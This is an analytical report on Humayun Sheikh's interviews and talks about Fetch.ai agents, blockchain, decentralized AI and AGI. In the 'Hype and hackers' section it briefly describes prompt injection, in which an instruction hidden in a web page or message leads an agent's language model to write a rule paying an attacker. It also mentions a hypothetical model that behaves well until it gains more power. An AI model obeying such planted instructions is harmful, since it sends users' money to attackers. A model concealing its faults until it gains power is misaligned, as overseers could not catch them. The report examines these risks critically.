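# Humayun Sheikh's interviews and conference talks on the future of AI

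## Who is Humayun Sheikh, and what was he saying before ChatGPT?

Humayun Sheikh co-founded and runs Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, that builds AI agents. An agent is software that pursues a goal for a user by taking actions, such as booking or paying, as well as producing text. Fetch.ai also runs a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, with no single owner. Sheikh has promoted agents in interviews and conference talks since 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He has also given his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

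His background is partly in commodities. BeInCrypto's *Humayun Sheikh*, a short profile, describes him as leading teams at two technology ventures, uVue and itzMe, and at a commodities company, Mettalis Group. The notes to BlockHash's podcast episode *Humayun Sheikh* (26 February 2021) also mention algorithmic trading and credit him with work on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. This is probably a mistake for DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, which comes up in nearly every introduction he gets.

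Sheikh's own words from before ChatGPT survive in a few written interviews and in press reports based on company statements. His podcasts and talks left show notes and organisers' blurbs, which indicate his topics fairly well but are poor evidence of what he argued. General searches for his name found no Web Summit session or Davos talk, though nobody has searched those events' own programmes for him.

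### The DeepMind investment

Sources disagree about Sheikh's part in DeepMind. CoinDesk's *Humayun Sheikh*, a speaker biography for its 2025 Consensus conference, calls him "a founding investor". The AI Summit New York's *Humayun Sheikh*, from 2023, calls him "an early investor", and the podcast Epicenter calls him "the first investor". Pamela Whitby's *AI, machine learning, blockchain*, a September 2018 interview for the travel-industry events company EyeforTravel, calls him a "former lead investor". A lead investor sets the terms of a funding round and usually puts in the most money, while an early investor may have made only one small investment.

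Whitby adds that Sheikh worked alongside Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and sold his stake when Google bought the company. She does not quote him on how much he invested or when. Both conference biographies say he supported the commercialisation of DeepMind's early technology, but neither gives details.

Companies House, the British register of companies, lists everyone who has served as a director of DeepMind, and Sheikh is not among them. Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist, joined the board in February 2011, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, joined that December. Accounts of DeepMind's funding usually name Founders Fund, Horizons Ventures, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Tallinn, and leave Sheikh out. This counts somewhat against "lead investor", but it doesn't refute his having invested, since a small shareholder would have no board seat and might well go unmentioned.

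Companies House records an annual return for DeepMind, made up to 23 September 2011, "with full list of shareholders", which could largely settle whether Sheikh invested. Anyone who held shares then should appear on the list, personally or through a company. Without a citation to that list or similar evidence, the investment is plausible but unconfirmed, and "early investor" is the safest wording.

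His link to people at DeepMind is better supported. Toby Simpson, who co-founded Fetch.ai with Sheikh and the Sheffield professor Thomas Hain, had been DeepMind's head of software design, according to Whitby. In crypto.news' *Unpacking the Economic Internet with Fetch.AI CTO Toby Simpson*, Simpson said he spent a few years with Hassabis's team at the start and talked with Sheikh during that time about a digital world large enough to represent a whole economy. He did not mention Sheikh's money there.

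### Agents, a ledger and a token

Simpson's 2019 interview is the fullest early account of what the founders meant to build. They imagined giving every useful thing, such as a car, a sensor in the car, a set of data or a person, its own software representative. Fetch.ai called this an autonomous economic agent, which finds, negotiates and pays for things on its owner's behalf. Many agents together form a multi-agent system, in which they find one another and divide a task among themselves.

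Simpson thought a phone might carry 20 or 30 agents, each offering a small piece of information. He said that if everyone on one London street puts their phone away at the same moment, it has probably started to rain, and somebody might pay to know that.

When the founders first discussed the idea, they could not see how to build it. Billions of agents would need more computing power than the founders had, a way to prove identity, and a way to pay. In Simpson's telling, blockchain supplied all of this. An owner downloads the software and creates a pair of cryptographic keys, which serve as the agent's identity. The owner then gives the agent some tokens to spend, which are tradable units on a blockchain. Fetch.ai's token is called FET. The agent connects to one or more nodes, the computers that run the network, and searches for other agents through a layer called the Open Economic Framework.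 An agent that needs data about London can position itself near the nodes that specialise in London. Once two agents agree, the ledger records the payment.

Nodes earn tokens by serving agents, so more agents should make it profitable to run more nodes, which should add capacity. Simpson said that the design had "no theoretical scaling point". That was optimistic as a general claim about blockchains, because on many of them every node repeats the same checks. Extra computers then make the record harder to tamper with but don't speed up the blockchain. Fetch.ai needed a special ledger design to avoid this problem, and Simpson said that it had one.

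This scheme used machine learning largely for matchmaking. Simpson described a network "constantly learning how to connect a buyer and a seller together". The scheme did not depend on a large language model, a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Sheikh only later described agents as the part that acts on such a model's output. The product has since moved towards consumers, and Fetch.ai's home page, *Search and Discover*, now offers a personal agent that books flights and dinners.

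The FET token gives Sheikh a financial interest in his own forecasts. Fetch.ai raised $6 million by selling FET through the Binance exchange, and agents spend it on the network's services, so a forecast that agents will run commerce also implies demand for FET. That interest is a reason to treat everything he says about agents with some caution, although the two conference biographies do not state how much FET he owns.

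### Booking a room without Booking.com

Sheikh's 2018 conversation with Whitby contains the earliest full version of his pitch. He said only companies with huge stores of data could run effective AI, so the benefits went to companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. He wanted small firms and individuals to benefit too. He was also fairly sober about blockchain. A travel company, he said, should ask whether a project cuts costs and whether it removes friction, and drop it if the answer is no. "This is pure economics," he said. He didn't expect any big corporation to rebuild itself around a blockchain, so he proposed an agent that would sit between a company's old systems and the new network.

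Hotel booking was his main example. Today a traveller searches on a search engine or a booking site, compares the results and pays, and the site takes a commission. In Sheikh's version, the traveller's agent already has the traveller's preferences and looks for agents that represent hotels or even single rooms. He imagined each room as an agent that would monitor its own condition and report a broken television. The traveller's agent picks the best match, agrees a price and books the room without the traveller needing to be involved. Payment goes directly to the hotel.

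He told Whitby that a platform like Airbnb adds about 10% to the consumer's cost, compared with 0.1% for a decentralized system. On a €200 room, that would be a fee of €20 compared with 20 cents. He later told Unite.AI, an online publication about AI, that the saving was up to 10%.

The 0.1% covers only the transaction, while a platform's fee also pays for finding customers, dealing with cancellations, screening out fraud and handling complaints. Sheikh acknowledged part of this. He granted that "there has to be an independent trust mechanism", and proposed ratings on a ledger that nobody can "fiddle with". A ledger can stop a hotel from deleting a bad review, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer ever stayed there. Somebody would have to be paid to check, so the saving would be smaller than the headline figure. The traveller might not receive that saving, since the hotel could keep its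 price the same.

By then, Fetch.ai had partnered with wi-Q Technologies, a mobile-ordering firm in the hospitality industry. Their joint announcement described a more modest use, an agent that offers guests a late checkout based on how much alcohol they ordered the day before. Whitby reported that the first agents would be fully deployable only by the end of 2019.

### Paying drivers not to park

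Two years later, on 12 November 2020, Sheikh's company Fetch.ai and the Munich blockchain company Datarella launched a parking trial at a city-centre property of Connex Buildings (SiliconANGLE, 2020). An app named M-Zone would let the holders of parking spaces and the drivers who wanted them settle prices automatically, according to Carey (2020) in *Munich mobility trial rewards users for not parking*.

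Suppose the garage is nearly full. The agent for a parking space raises the price to €15, but the driver's agent has instructions to pay no more than €12. They may agree on a price in between. If they don't, the system can direct the driver to another garage or offer a reward for leaving the car at home. Fast Company also described the demand-based prices, suggestions of other garages, and rewards for staying away.

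Reports differ on what the driver got. Fast Company mentioned public transport passes. Sheikh told Electronics360 (2020) about "digital coins in their wallets", and Datarella's Rebecca Johnson told Carey that users could exchange the token for ordinary money or other cryptocurrencies. The coins would be FET during the trial, but Sheikh added that in the longer term "any token could be used for the incentive". This is a notable concession from the head of a company with its own token, because the parking scheme could then succeed without creating lasting demand for FET.

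The mechanism makes economic sense. When parking costs the same at every hour, drivers have no financial reason to avoid the busy ones. The reward is harder to design because the garage has to know who would otherwise have driven. Paying everyone who doesn't park would reward people who were going to take the train anyway, while paying only regular parkers would give people a reason to start parking regularly.

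It is also unclear what the blockchain was for. A single landlord can change prices and hand out credits from an ordinary database. A shared ledger becomes more useful when many owners who do not trust one another pool their spaces. The plan was to reach that stage in 2021 by expanding within Munich and elsewhere, with a city-wide project for the IAA Mobility trade show that September. The reports from November 2020 describe intentions, so they cannot show whether anyone left the car at home. When Fetch.ai and Datarella later formed a micromobility partnership, Sheikh told Forkast.News that it grew out of the Munich work and served the long-term goal of "an entirely autonomous agent-based digital economy".

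### The trader's case

Around the same time, Sheikh was applying agents to his old trade, commodities. In Crowdfund Insider's *Humayun Sheikh*, he promoted Mettalex, an exchange for commodity derivatives. He said it would reduce price manipulation and administrative cost by turning positions in commodities into tokens and letting programs on a blockchain carry out the trades. The interview is undated, but it refers to Britain's ban on selling crypto derivatives to the public, which took effect in January 2021, as already in force. A CoinDesk video listing describes him as Mettalex's chief executive.

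In that interview, he defined an efficient market as one with many economic agents who together predict prices well. He meant traders, but his definition is close to the theory behind Fetch.ai, which puts software in their place. He called agents "our bread and butter" and described them as "futuristic, but you need deployment".

The notes to his episode of the DeFi Download, a podcast from Radix, give an example of the same idea. A user has lent money to a pool on a blockchain. A model predicts a "rug pull", in which the people behind a project run off with the funds, and the user withdraws in time. The prediction leads directly to action, without a chatbot. The notes are undated, but they list a connection to the wider Cosmos family of blockchains as still to come.

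Real Vision (2020) filmed an interview with him on 24 November 2020 and released it on 10 December. Its notes summarise a broader argument that public ledgers produce a wealth of open data and that AI will benefit from it. They also mention unintended consequences of autonomous systems and possible remedies, but give no details of either. The argument about open data is limited because ledger data consists mostly of transactions. These are plenty for predicting a run on a lending pool, but of little use for predicting which hotel someone would like.

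Two more appearances probably belong to this period. TOKEN2049's *Leveraging AI & Layer 2 Blockchain Solutions*, a talk at the crypto conference's London edition, covered automated finance, mobility and ways to run more transactions on top of an existing blockchain. In Outlier Ventures' *AI in the Web3 Space, with Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai*, he discussed "sovereign agents" as successors to assistants like Amazon's Alexa. Neither listing is dated, but neither mentions language models, and anyone discussing the limits of virtual assistants after November 2022 would most likely have mentioned ChatGPT before Alexa. The podcast was also a friendly setting for Sheikh, since Whitby listed the host's firm, as "Outlier Investors", among Fetch.ai's backers.

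### AGI, "still quite far away"

Sheikh made his clearest statement on AGI from these years in the Unite.AI interview. The interview refers to the second quarter of 2021 as still to come, so it dates from early 2021 at the latest, and most likely from the winter of 2020–21. He said AGI was "still quite far away" and doubted that it could cover its costs. He thought DeepMind would probably have failed without Google. But he allowed that a breakthrough might surprise everyone.

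The doubt about money fits what he had told travel companies in 2018, that a project had to cut costs or remove friction. A laboratory that aims at general intelligence may do neither for years while its wage and computing bills grow. DeepMind is a fair example. It sold itself to Google little more than three years after its founding, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. But Facebook had courted it as well, so the sale is better evidence that DeepMind needed a rich owner than that it needed Google in particular. It is also weak evidence that AGI cannot be profitable, because a young company can run out of cash long before anyone learns what its product would have been worth.

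Because Sheikh allowed for a surprise, his forecast is consistent with both a distant AGI and a sudden one, which makes it hard to fault but less informative. His commercial judgement was more definite. If general intelligence was remote and unprofitable, a start-up should build narrow agents that could earn money soon, as Fetch.ai was trying to do. A parking agent, for example, needs a price limit and a rule for haggling, but it doesn't need to understand language.

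## How did ChatGPT change his case for agents?

Fetch.ai's early agents could haggle over a parking space, but only within limits that someone had already written in machine-readable form. ChatGPT let people give instructions in ordinary language. Sheikh welcomed it as publicity for an idea he had promoted for four years. In Cooling's interview *Fetch.ai CEO Shares Insights on 2023 Roadmap and Micro Agent Launch*, published by Cryptonews on 17 March 2023, Sheikh said that ChatGPT had given many people an "Aha" moment. He called such tools "the tip of the iceberg" because Fetch.ai's agents could also act.

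From then on, he described the language model as working out what a person wants and his agents as doing it. The fullest records of this argument are an April 2023 article that quotes his answers and a machine-generated transcript of a January 2024 television interview.

### "Then pay Alice"

On 6 April 2023, Sheikh told the financial news site Kitco how a language model and Fetch.ai's software divide the work. Finneseth's *AI and blockchain* quotes Sheikh's simplest example, a rule that if $50 arrives in account 1, the software should pay Alice. The user types the request in plain English, and the language model turns it into a rule with an account, an amount and a payee. Fetch.ai's software then watches the account and sends the money without using the language model again. This is a sensible design because writing the rule, the step most likely to go wrong, happens only once, at the start,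 when the user can still read the rule and correct it.

The example is also simple enough that a bank could offer the same rule through a form with three boxes. Sheikh said the tasks could be "extremely complex" too. A language model would be more useful for those, since few people would fill in a form to plan a week's travel with two children and a fixed budget.

Fetch.ai's wallet, the program in which users hold their tokens, had gained a chat field that looked up information, but Finneseth reported that paying by text ("send eighty dollars to John") was still to come. According to VentureBeat, the wallet's assistant sent its language queries to a GPT-based model, so Fetch.ai, which promised independence from the technology giants, probably depended on OpenAI for its language model.

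In The Block's *Fetch.ai announces fresh funding at a $250 million valuation* (29 March 2023), Sheikh said that current AI tools didn't help people with routine tasks and that Fetch.ai would be a "game changer". Developers could build its agents into applications like ChatGPT to complete those tasks. Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia and OpenTable. Sheikh's complaint was still broadly fair, because most early plugins left the user to finish the purchase on the partner's site. But the companies that made the language models were already working on completing such tasks, and he did not discuss that competition in either of the longer interviews.

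Fetch.ai also made its agents easier to build. Sheikh admitted to Cooling that the original framework for autonomous economic agents had a "steep learning curve". He compared its replacement, the microagent, with a microservice, a small program that does one job inside a larger application. Companies normally keep their microservices to themselves, but microagents from different companies can find one another on Fetch.ai's network. One might check a hotel's free rooms while another takes the payment. He expected them to support an economy "without intermediaries" in transport, household services and finance.

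By the end of the year, users reached Fetch.ai's agents through a language model. Imperial College London's *Imperial AI initiative I-X to collaborate with Fetch.ai on 'new AI economy'* (2023), dated 29 November, described Fetch.ai's core product as DeltaV, which joined language models to agents. Silverman, who wrote the notice, said users would book flights or home cleaning through a chat window, while businesses ran agents that checked availability and accepted the bookings.

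A week later, on 6 December, Sheikh spoke in New York. The AI Summit New York's *Fetch.ai. An open platform for the AI Economy* (2023) gives only a title and a biography, and the summit's speaker page lists another session, about open-source machine-learning tools. Neither shows what he argued. The Buzzsprout notes for his 2023 episode of the Cryptonews podcast list large language models alongside agent-based trading tools, so he had probably kept his older interest in automated trading.

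### Hype and hackers

According to Cooling, FET rose 550% in February 2023 as traders looked for anything connected with AI. The press release for that interview, Cryptonews' *Fetch.ai Surges 550% as CEO Reveals How its Tech Will Create New Economy* (2023), put the rise in its headline. Many AI tokens then fell steeply, and critics called the gains hype. Sheikh replied through Finneseth that Fetch.ai was "coming out of an R&D phase and starting to reveal working technology". He pointed to supply chains and energy distribution as likely uses.

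This is a weak defence of the price. Working technology might justify some increase, but neither Finneseth nor Cooling reported a change in the product nearly as large as the rally. The company also gained from the excitement. DWF Labs, a crypto investment firm, agreed to invest $40 million through a mix of shares and FET, and Sheikh told The Block that the talks had begun in late January. He was more candid a year later, when he told CoinDesk that "crypto generally looks for something in every cycle" and that AI seemed to be the latest thing. He added that there were also genuine reasons for the interest and that he preferred not to comment on token trading.

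When Finneseth asked what the next major advance would be, Sheikh named "autonomous systems that can operate on decentralized networks", which would make decisions, carry out transactions and complete complex tasks without a middleman. He expected large gains in supply chains, finance and logistics. He gave no date or measure, so his prediction would be hard to disprove.

Kitco's page linked to a story in which the blockchain developer Andre Cronje took the opposite view, that AI was not yet compatible with blockchain. One difficulty is that the many computers on a blockchain cannot each rerun a large model. Sheikh's scheme avoids this by running the model elsewhere and recording only the resulting transaction on the blockchain. As a result, the record proves that Alice received $50, but not that the user asked for the payment.

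His answer about danger has the same weakness. Sheikh called hackers the biggest threat to platforms that combine AI and blockchain, and the article's response was strong security and regular audits of smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. An auditor can check the code that pays Alice. But an attacker could hide an instruction in a web page or message that the language model reads, causing it to write a rule that pays the attacker. The audited contract would still carry out that rule. On bias and copyright, he said only that they were big topics that "require careful consideration".

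### From phone books to agents

Sheikh made his argument most fully in an interview with CoinDesk (2024) on 24 January. The interviewer opened with the discussion of AI and blockchain at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before.

Sheikh argued that commerce changes whenever people get a new way to communicate or find things. People used to look up a business in the phone book and call it. Then websites arrived, and e-commerce "resulted in a lot of big aggregators", by which he meant large companies that gather information, products or services and stand between buyers and sellers. He said the top technology companies were "all aggregators", which is an exaggeration. The description fits Google and Amazon well, but Apple earns most of its money from devices and Nvidia from chips.

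With the new AI, he said, "you don't need those aggregators". An agent could find the right model for a task and connect it to the services, people and businesses it needed. When a user gives ChatGPT an objective, it explains what to do, "but it doesn't actually do it". Agents would break the objective into smaller pieces, carry them out and assemble the result. He thought developers would benefit too, because they could build small components that connect to one another automatically, without paying for one large, expensive system.

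### Why a payment has to be exact

An agent that acts on a language model's output can act on its mistakes. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. Sheikh called this "the strength and the weakness all in one". Invention is welcome in a picture or a film, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to get from one town to another if the model suggests a spaceship. Nor does anybody want a payment program that might send $100, $1,000 or $1 million.

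He said actions must therefore be deterministic, so that the same instruction always produces the same result. Payments need this, but they also need the result to be correct, and a deterministic program could still send $1,000 every time someone asks for $100. That error would be easier to find than an occasional one because it would happen every time.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Sheikh gave no figures, but suppose, as an illustration, that booking a trip takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent would get the whole trip right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To raise that to 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time. A check that caught and corrected half the mistakes would raise accuracy to 97.5% for each step and about 78% for the whole trip. Real errors are often not independent,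 since a wrong date at the start can spoil every later booking.

Fetch.ai had announced a joint project on this problem in December 2023 with SingularityNET, a company that runs a decentralized network for AI services. Sheikh described the remedies to CoinDesk only briefly:

- Narrow data sets would restrict the model to a particular job, such as rail travel, and leave out spaceships.
- Retrieval would look up relevant documents, such as today's timetable, and give them to the model before it answers.
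- Neurosymbolic AI would combine a neural network, which is good at interpreting language, with explicit facts and logical rules. A rule could reject a connecting train that leaves before the first one arrives.

All of these should reduce errors, but Sheikh's conclusion, "hence, no hallucinations", goes too far. A model can misread a correct timetable, and a rule stops only the mistakes somebody anticipated. A transfer of exactly $80 to the wrong John would pass a check on the amount.

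His colleagues were more careful. Jones and Silverman's undated report of an event at Imperial, *Fetch.ai embeds itself in I-X community at intro event*, quoted programme director Sana Wajid on the company's work with the university's researchers on symbolic verification and planning. The team said that reliable, predictable performance was a challenge it was still addressing. Edward FitzGerald, the chief technology officer, expected automated chores to need "simple approvals at most" from customers. An approval would be a good defence against paying the wrong person if customers read what they approve.

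### A ledger for data and income

In January 2024 Sheikh gave copyright, which he had left aside in April 2023, as a reason to use a blockchain. He told CoinDesk that record-keeping in AI was poor, and that people were not checking where training data came from or who held the rights to it. He also wanted a record of income, because individuals who train a model together need a way to charge for it and divide the proceeds, or they may have to hand the model to a big corporation.

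Three photographers who train a model on their own pictures could do this fairly simply. Each would put a dated digital fingerprint of her files on the ledger. When a customer paid to use the model, a program on the blockchain would split the fee among them. Fetch.ai already had a product for the training stage, CoLearn, which VentureBeat described as a way to collaborate on a model without leaking data.

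The fingerprint proves that someone registered the files by a certain date, but not that she took the pictures or that nobody added other people's pictures to the training data. Dividing the money is harder still. Equal shares reward a photographer who contributed almost nothing, and payment per picture rewards quantity. A fairer split would depend on how much worse the model would be without each collection, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large model. A blockchain can carry out whatever split the photographers choose, but so could a contract and a bank account. The case for a blockchain is stronger when thousands of strangers contribute and no one trusts the organiser.

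The interviewer asked whether this would happen in the next five years. Sheikh replied that it was already starting and that he was sure it would take "less than five years", which gives him until January 2029. A few models with such records might be enough to fulfil that forecast, even if nearly all the others did not use blockchain. He also seems to have questioned whether crypto would be allowed to play this role and whether it was doing so yet, although the transcript does not clearly separate the speakers. The conversation moved on before he answered either question.

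### Who runs the directory?

Sheikh's history of commerce is incomplete at the beginning, because the phone book was an aggregator too. Its publisher gathered businesses in one place and sold them larger entries. Search engines later did much the same for websites. Agents also need a directory, because a traveller's agent has to find a hotel's agent before the two can bargain. Whoever runs the directory decides which hotels appear first and could charge them for that position.

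Fetch.ai's hotel service already depended on an intermediary. By late March 2023, the company had launched travel agents that could reach more than 770,000 hotels through Amadeus, a distribution system that connects hotels with the businesses that sell their rooms (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Fetch.ai presumably used Amadeus because it had already gathered the hotels, the service that makes an aggregator hard to replace.

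Sheikh did not address the directory problem in the Kitco or CoinDesk interviews. He came closest at the Imperial event, where he said that suppliers could do business "without paying significant commission rates to the aggregator platforms", but also that he saw "a place for aggregators in providing verifications for suppliers". This is more plausible than his claim to CoinDesk that nobody needs aggregators. It is also a large concession, because verification costs money, and a company that customers trust to do it can charge suppliers for approval. The notes to Fischer's later podcast, *Humayun Sheikh on the Agentic Web, Trust, and the Agentic Economy*, mention "trusted lists" as one of his protections against scams, but somebody has to decide who goes on those lists.

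His company has since built a directory of its own. In a rapid-fire round with CoinDesk, he named better "search and discovery" as AI's biggest benefit. By August 2025 he was saying "We are creating a search engine", according to a press release carried by FXStreet (2025). Fetch.ai's post *Google Indexed the Web. Now Something Has to Index the Agents* (2026) compares its Agentverse platform with Google, yet promises "No middleman. No aggregator. No platform fee." Google doesn't charge websites for an ordinary listing either. It makes its money from advertisers who pay to appear above those listings.

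The best defence of Fetch.ai's design is that its list of agents is separate from its search engine. The list, the Almanac, is on a blockchain, where any agent can look up the addresses and abilities of others, so a competitor could in principle build a better search engine using the same list. But Agentverse does the ranking, and Fetch.ai sets the rules. Agentverse's *Ranking* explains that verified agents get priority and that successful use through ASI:One, Fetch.ai's own chatbot, improves an agent's rating.

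Another ingredient is a score modelled on Google's PageRank. *Introducing AgentRank* (2025) explains that Fetch.ai looks at the messages agents sent one another over the past 30 days. An agent scores well if many high-scoring agents contact it. Fetch.ai ignores messages between agents with the same owner, so that nobody can build a reputation by having their own agents message each other, though a person with several accounts might evade this rule. A new hotel's agent starts at the bottom because it has no messages.

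Those messages could also protect Fetch.ai from competitors. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, point out that there is no open, global record of agents' interactions, and that evidence of which agents people use is fragmented and private. A rival that copied the Almanac would have the agents' names but might lack the history needed to rank them. The power this would give Fetch.ai is fairly plain from its advertising. Its page for companies, *Global Business Registry*, warns that "Unverified brands are not rejected - they are invisible". The 2026 post promises early registrants "a structural advantage that late entrants cannot shortcut". Such an advantage would hurt many of the small firms that Sheikh wanted to free from Google and Amazon.

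Fetch.ai is far from a monopoly, though. The peer-reviewed *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* compares five prominent approaches, some centralized and some not. One of them, described by AGNTCY (2026), spreads its index over many servers so that no central authority owns the list, but someone still has to rank the results. Another registry, described on DEV Community, already combines agents from Agentverse and several other directories into one search. Its users depend less on Fetch.ai, but they rely on an aggregator of directories to do so. If agents do bring down commissions, it will probably be more because such directories compete than because they disappear.

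## Why does he say AI should be decentralized?

In a round of rapid-fire questions, CoinDesk asked Sheikh to name AI's biggest risk, and he answered "non inclusion and corporate control". The clip is undated but most likely from early 2024, because it appears beside an advertisement for the 2024 Consensus conference, and CoinDesk's list of his videos places it above his 24 January interview.

In the January interview he told CoinDesk that most AI infrastructure was in "four or five big companies". He said OpenAI would never be open, because Microsoft and other corporations were paying for it. He used the word "inclusion" to mean that ordinary users and developers should take part in AI and share the income.

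Sheikh's remedy is decentralized AI, which spreads models, data, computing power or income among many independent parties. His reasoning is easy to follow when he presents this as an answer to concentrated wealth, but harder to defend when he also presents it as an answer to dangerous AI.

### A mistake nobody can see

He made the safety argument most fully on the cryptocurrency podcast Thinking Crypto. The episode survives as a machine-generated transcript, and Audible's *Humayun Sheikh Interview* (2024) dates it to 24 April. Sheikh traced his view to DeepMind, in which he called himself "the first investor", though no document yet confirms this. Google had plenty of computing power ("compute"), and Sheikh said that when it bought the company, he saw how expensive it was to train models and that "without compute you can't really do anything".

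A big corporation may not want to get AI wrong, Sheikh continued, "but they can get it wrong". His example was Google's picture software, apparently the image generator in Gemini, which in February 2024 had produced errors such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. He asked listeners to imagine a similar mistake in an AGI that teaches and assesses itself and "builds the wrong model in itself". Under centralized control, he said, "nobody can see it". If the system ran on a blockchain, a regulator could check whose data trained it, which agent took each action, and what the action cost.

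The Google example rather counts against his argument. Users noticed the pictures and posted them, and within days Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It could do so because it ran the only copy. If several hundred independent operators had each run one, someone would have had to persuade all of them to make the same change.

Sheikh's worry makes more sense for a fault that doesn't show in the output, such as a model that behaves well until it has more power. But a ledger is least useful for such a fault, because it records payments and not what led the model to make them. Even a fully public model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can simply read.

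He granted that a centralized system could keep the same records, "but then who controls it is the question". That's a fair reply, because a company that keeps its own log can rewrite it. However, an operator can still leave things out of a shared ledger.

Openness and privacy are also in some tension. Sheikh said the decentralized version of Fetch.ai's agents was doing better than the centralized one because people wanted to keep control of their data, but he also promised that the regulator could "monitor all the time". Fetch.ai could protect users by putting only digital fingerprints of the data on the ledger, but the regulator would then have much less to look at.

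Sheikh did not expect to decentralize every part of AI. He called large language models "a big boys game" for three or four players, and expected big corporations to sell them in a package with cloud computing. A "smallish entity" such as Fetch.ai had to "sit above" the models. The agents would have many owners, but a few companies would still own the models that interpret people's instructions. Those companies could raise their prices or cut customers off, which is much of what Sheikh meant by corporate control.

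Sheikh did not expect centralized AI to disappear. He said some people would prefer it and others would prefer decentralized AI, but nobody would adopt decentralized systems unless they became at least as efficient. He also hoped AI would give the crypto industry a problem to solve, describing the industry's position as "we have this wonderful solution, but we don't have a problem".

### One token, two leaders

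On 27 March 2024, Fetch.ai announced that it was joining SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, a project for sharing and selling data, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance). Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability. In *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), Fetch.ai argued that its benefits were too great for a few to control, so it "must therefore be decentralized". Sheikh became the alliance's chairman, and SingularityNET's founder, Ben Goertzel, became its chief executive. Ocean's founders, Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon, joined them on the council.

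On Thinking Crypto, Sheikh explained the merger using the example of a trip from London to Paris. A general language model can describe how romantic Paris is, but the traveller also needs a weather forecast, a cab and a hotel. Sheikh thought this would take many specialist models. Ocean would supply data to train them, SingularityNET would research better kinds of model, and Fetch.ai would connect the results to real services and record what happened. A developer would get all of it with one token instead of three.

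To merge the tokens, the alliance planned to add 1.48 billion tokens to the supply of FET, with 867 million for holders of SingularityNET's token, AGIX, and 611 million for holders of Ocean's token, OCEAN. Each AGIX or OCEAN would convert into about 0.433 of the merged token, to be called ASI.

Fetch.ai put the combined value at $7.5 billion, while the launch press release, published by ITWeb Africa as *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), put it at $7.6 billion. Both figures are the market price multiplied by the total number of tokens that would exist, so neither was money the alliance could spend on computers.

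Sheikh denied that the merger would dilute FET holders. "The cake becomes bigger, the piece stays the same," he said. He was right about the value of their holdings on the day of the merger, provided the market had priced all three tokens sensibly. But the holders' share of the total supply would fall from 100% to about 44%, and their influence would fall with it wherever one token carries one vote. They also became exposed to whatever the holders of the new tokens did.

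The merger ran late, as Fetch.ai promised completion on 13 June in *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Finalize June 13 Merger* (2024), but CoinDesk dates the first phase to 1 July. Most exchanges still list the token as FET.

ITWeb Africa carried the launch release, which included separate statements from Goertzel and Sheikh. The release described the merger as a step that "accelerates the race" to AGI. Goertzel wrote about AGI and superintelligence, which he said no party "with their own biased interests" should own. Sheikh didn't mention either. His statements are mostly about who sells AI to whom. In the release, he promised "ethical and transparent AI" that would let developers deal directly with users and "bypass the traditional gatekeepers". In May he spoke, as chairman, of changing a direction "controlled by Big Tech".

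Only Goertzel gives dates. At a summit in Panama City on 1 March 2024, he said AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 and might come as early as 2027, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. He cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's projections of computing power, the progress of language models, and his own software, OpenCog Hyperon, which combines several kinds of AI. When Shapira asked him in 2026, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel still estimated about 2029, or 2027 at the earliest and 2032 at the latest. He expected a massive jump in ability six to twelve months after that.

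A search found no predicted date from Sheikh. On Thinking Crypto he said "we want to build artificial superintelligence, but that's down the line", which is compatible with both his earlier view that AGI was far off and Goertzel's forecast. The statement "the ASI Alliance expects AGI by 2029" therefore can't be assumed to be Sheikh's opinion, even though he chairs the alliance.

### Would an attacker have to hack every agent?

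Epicenter's podcast episode *Fetch AI*, which Friederike Ernst hosted and Metacast dates to 16 March 2024, lists the alignment problem among its topics. This is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. No full transcript turned up, so what Sheikh said about alignment is unknown.

An index of the episode on the data site Dria preserves a few seconds of the conversation. One speaker objects that agents could get hacked. The other answers that "every agent will have to be hacked", just as a thief would have to break into every wallet separately. The index does not label the speakers, but the second is presumably Sheikh.

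The answer works if each agent has its own weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of falling to an attack. If those chances are independent, about ten agents will fall and the other 990 will keep running. Now suppose all 1,000 rely on one piece of software with a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. The average loss is still ten agents, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once.

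Wallets themselves have failed in this way. In August 2022, thieves emptied thousands of wallets on the Solana blockchain, even though each wallet had a different secret key. Investigators linked the thefts to a single app, Slope, which had sent users' keys to an outside server.

Shared flaws are more likely if Sheikh's own forecast is right and three or four companies supply the language models. Thousands of separately owned agents would then depend on each model, and a hidden instruction that works against one agent may work against all the others using the same model. Preventing this would require different models and different code. Decentralization allows for that variety, but developers usually choose whatever is cheapest or works best, and many will choose the same thing.

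In a written Q&A with Cointelegraph on 5 September 2024, Sheikh argued that decentralized computing avoids a single point of failure, but conceded that it brings problems of coordination, scale and enforcing standards. Having no single point of failure helps when a data centre burns down or a government seizes a server, but it also makes a network difficult to shut down deliberately. If a customer uses ChatGPT to run a fraud, OpenAI can close the account. Fetch.ai could remove a fraudulent agent from its own search engine, but the agent's owner might keep running it elsewhere.

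Someone who wants to stop such an agent must first find out who owns it. In *38.1*, Filan (2024) interviewed the researcher Alan Chan about shared infrastructure for preventing harm from agents, including agent IDs. The cryptographic keys that Fetch.ai's agents carry do not reveal who owns an agent or where a court could find that person.

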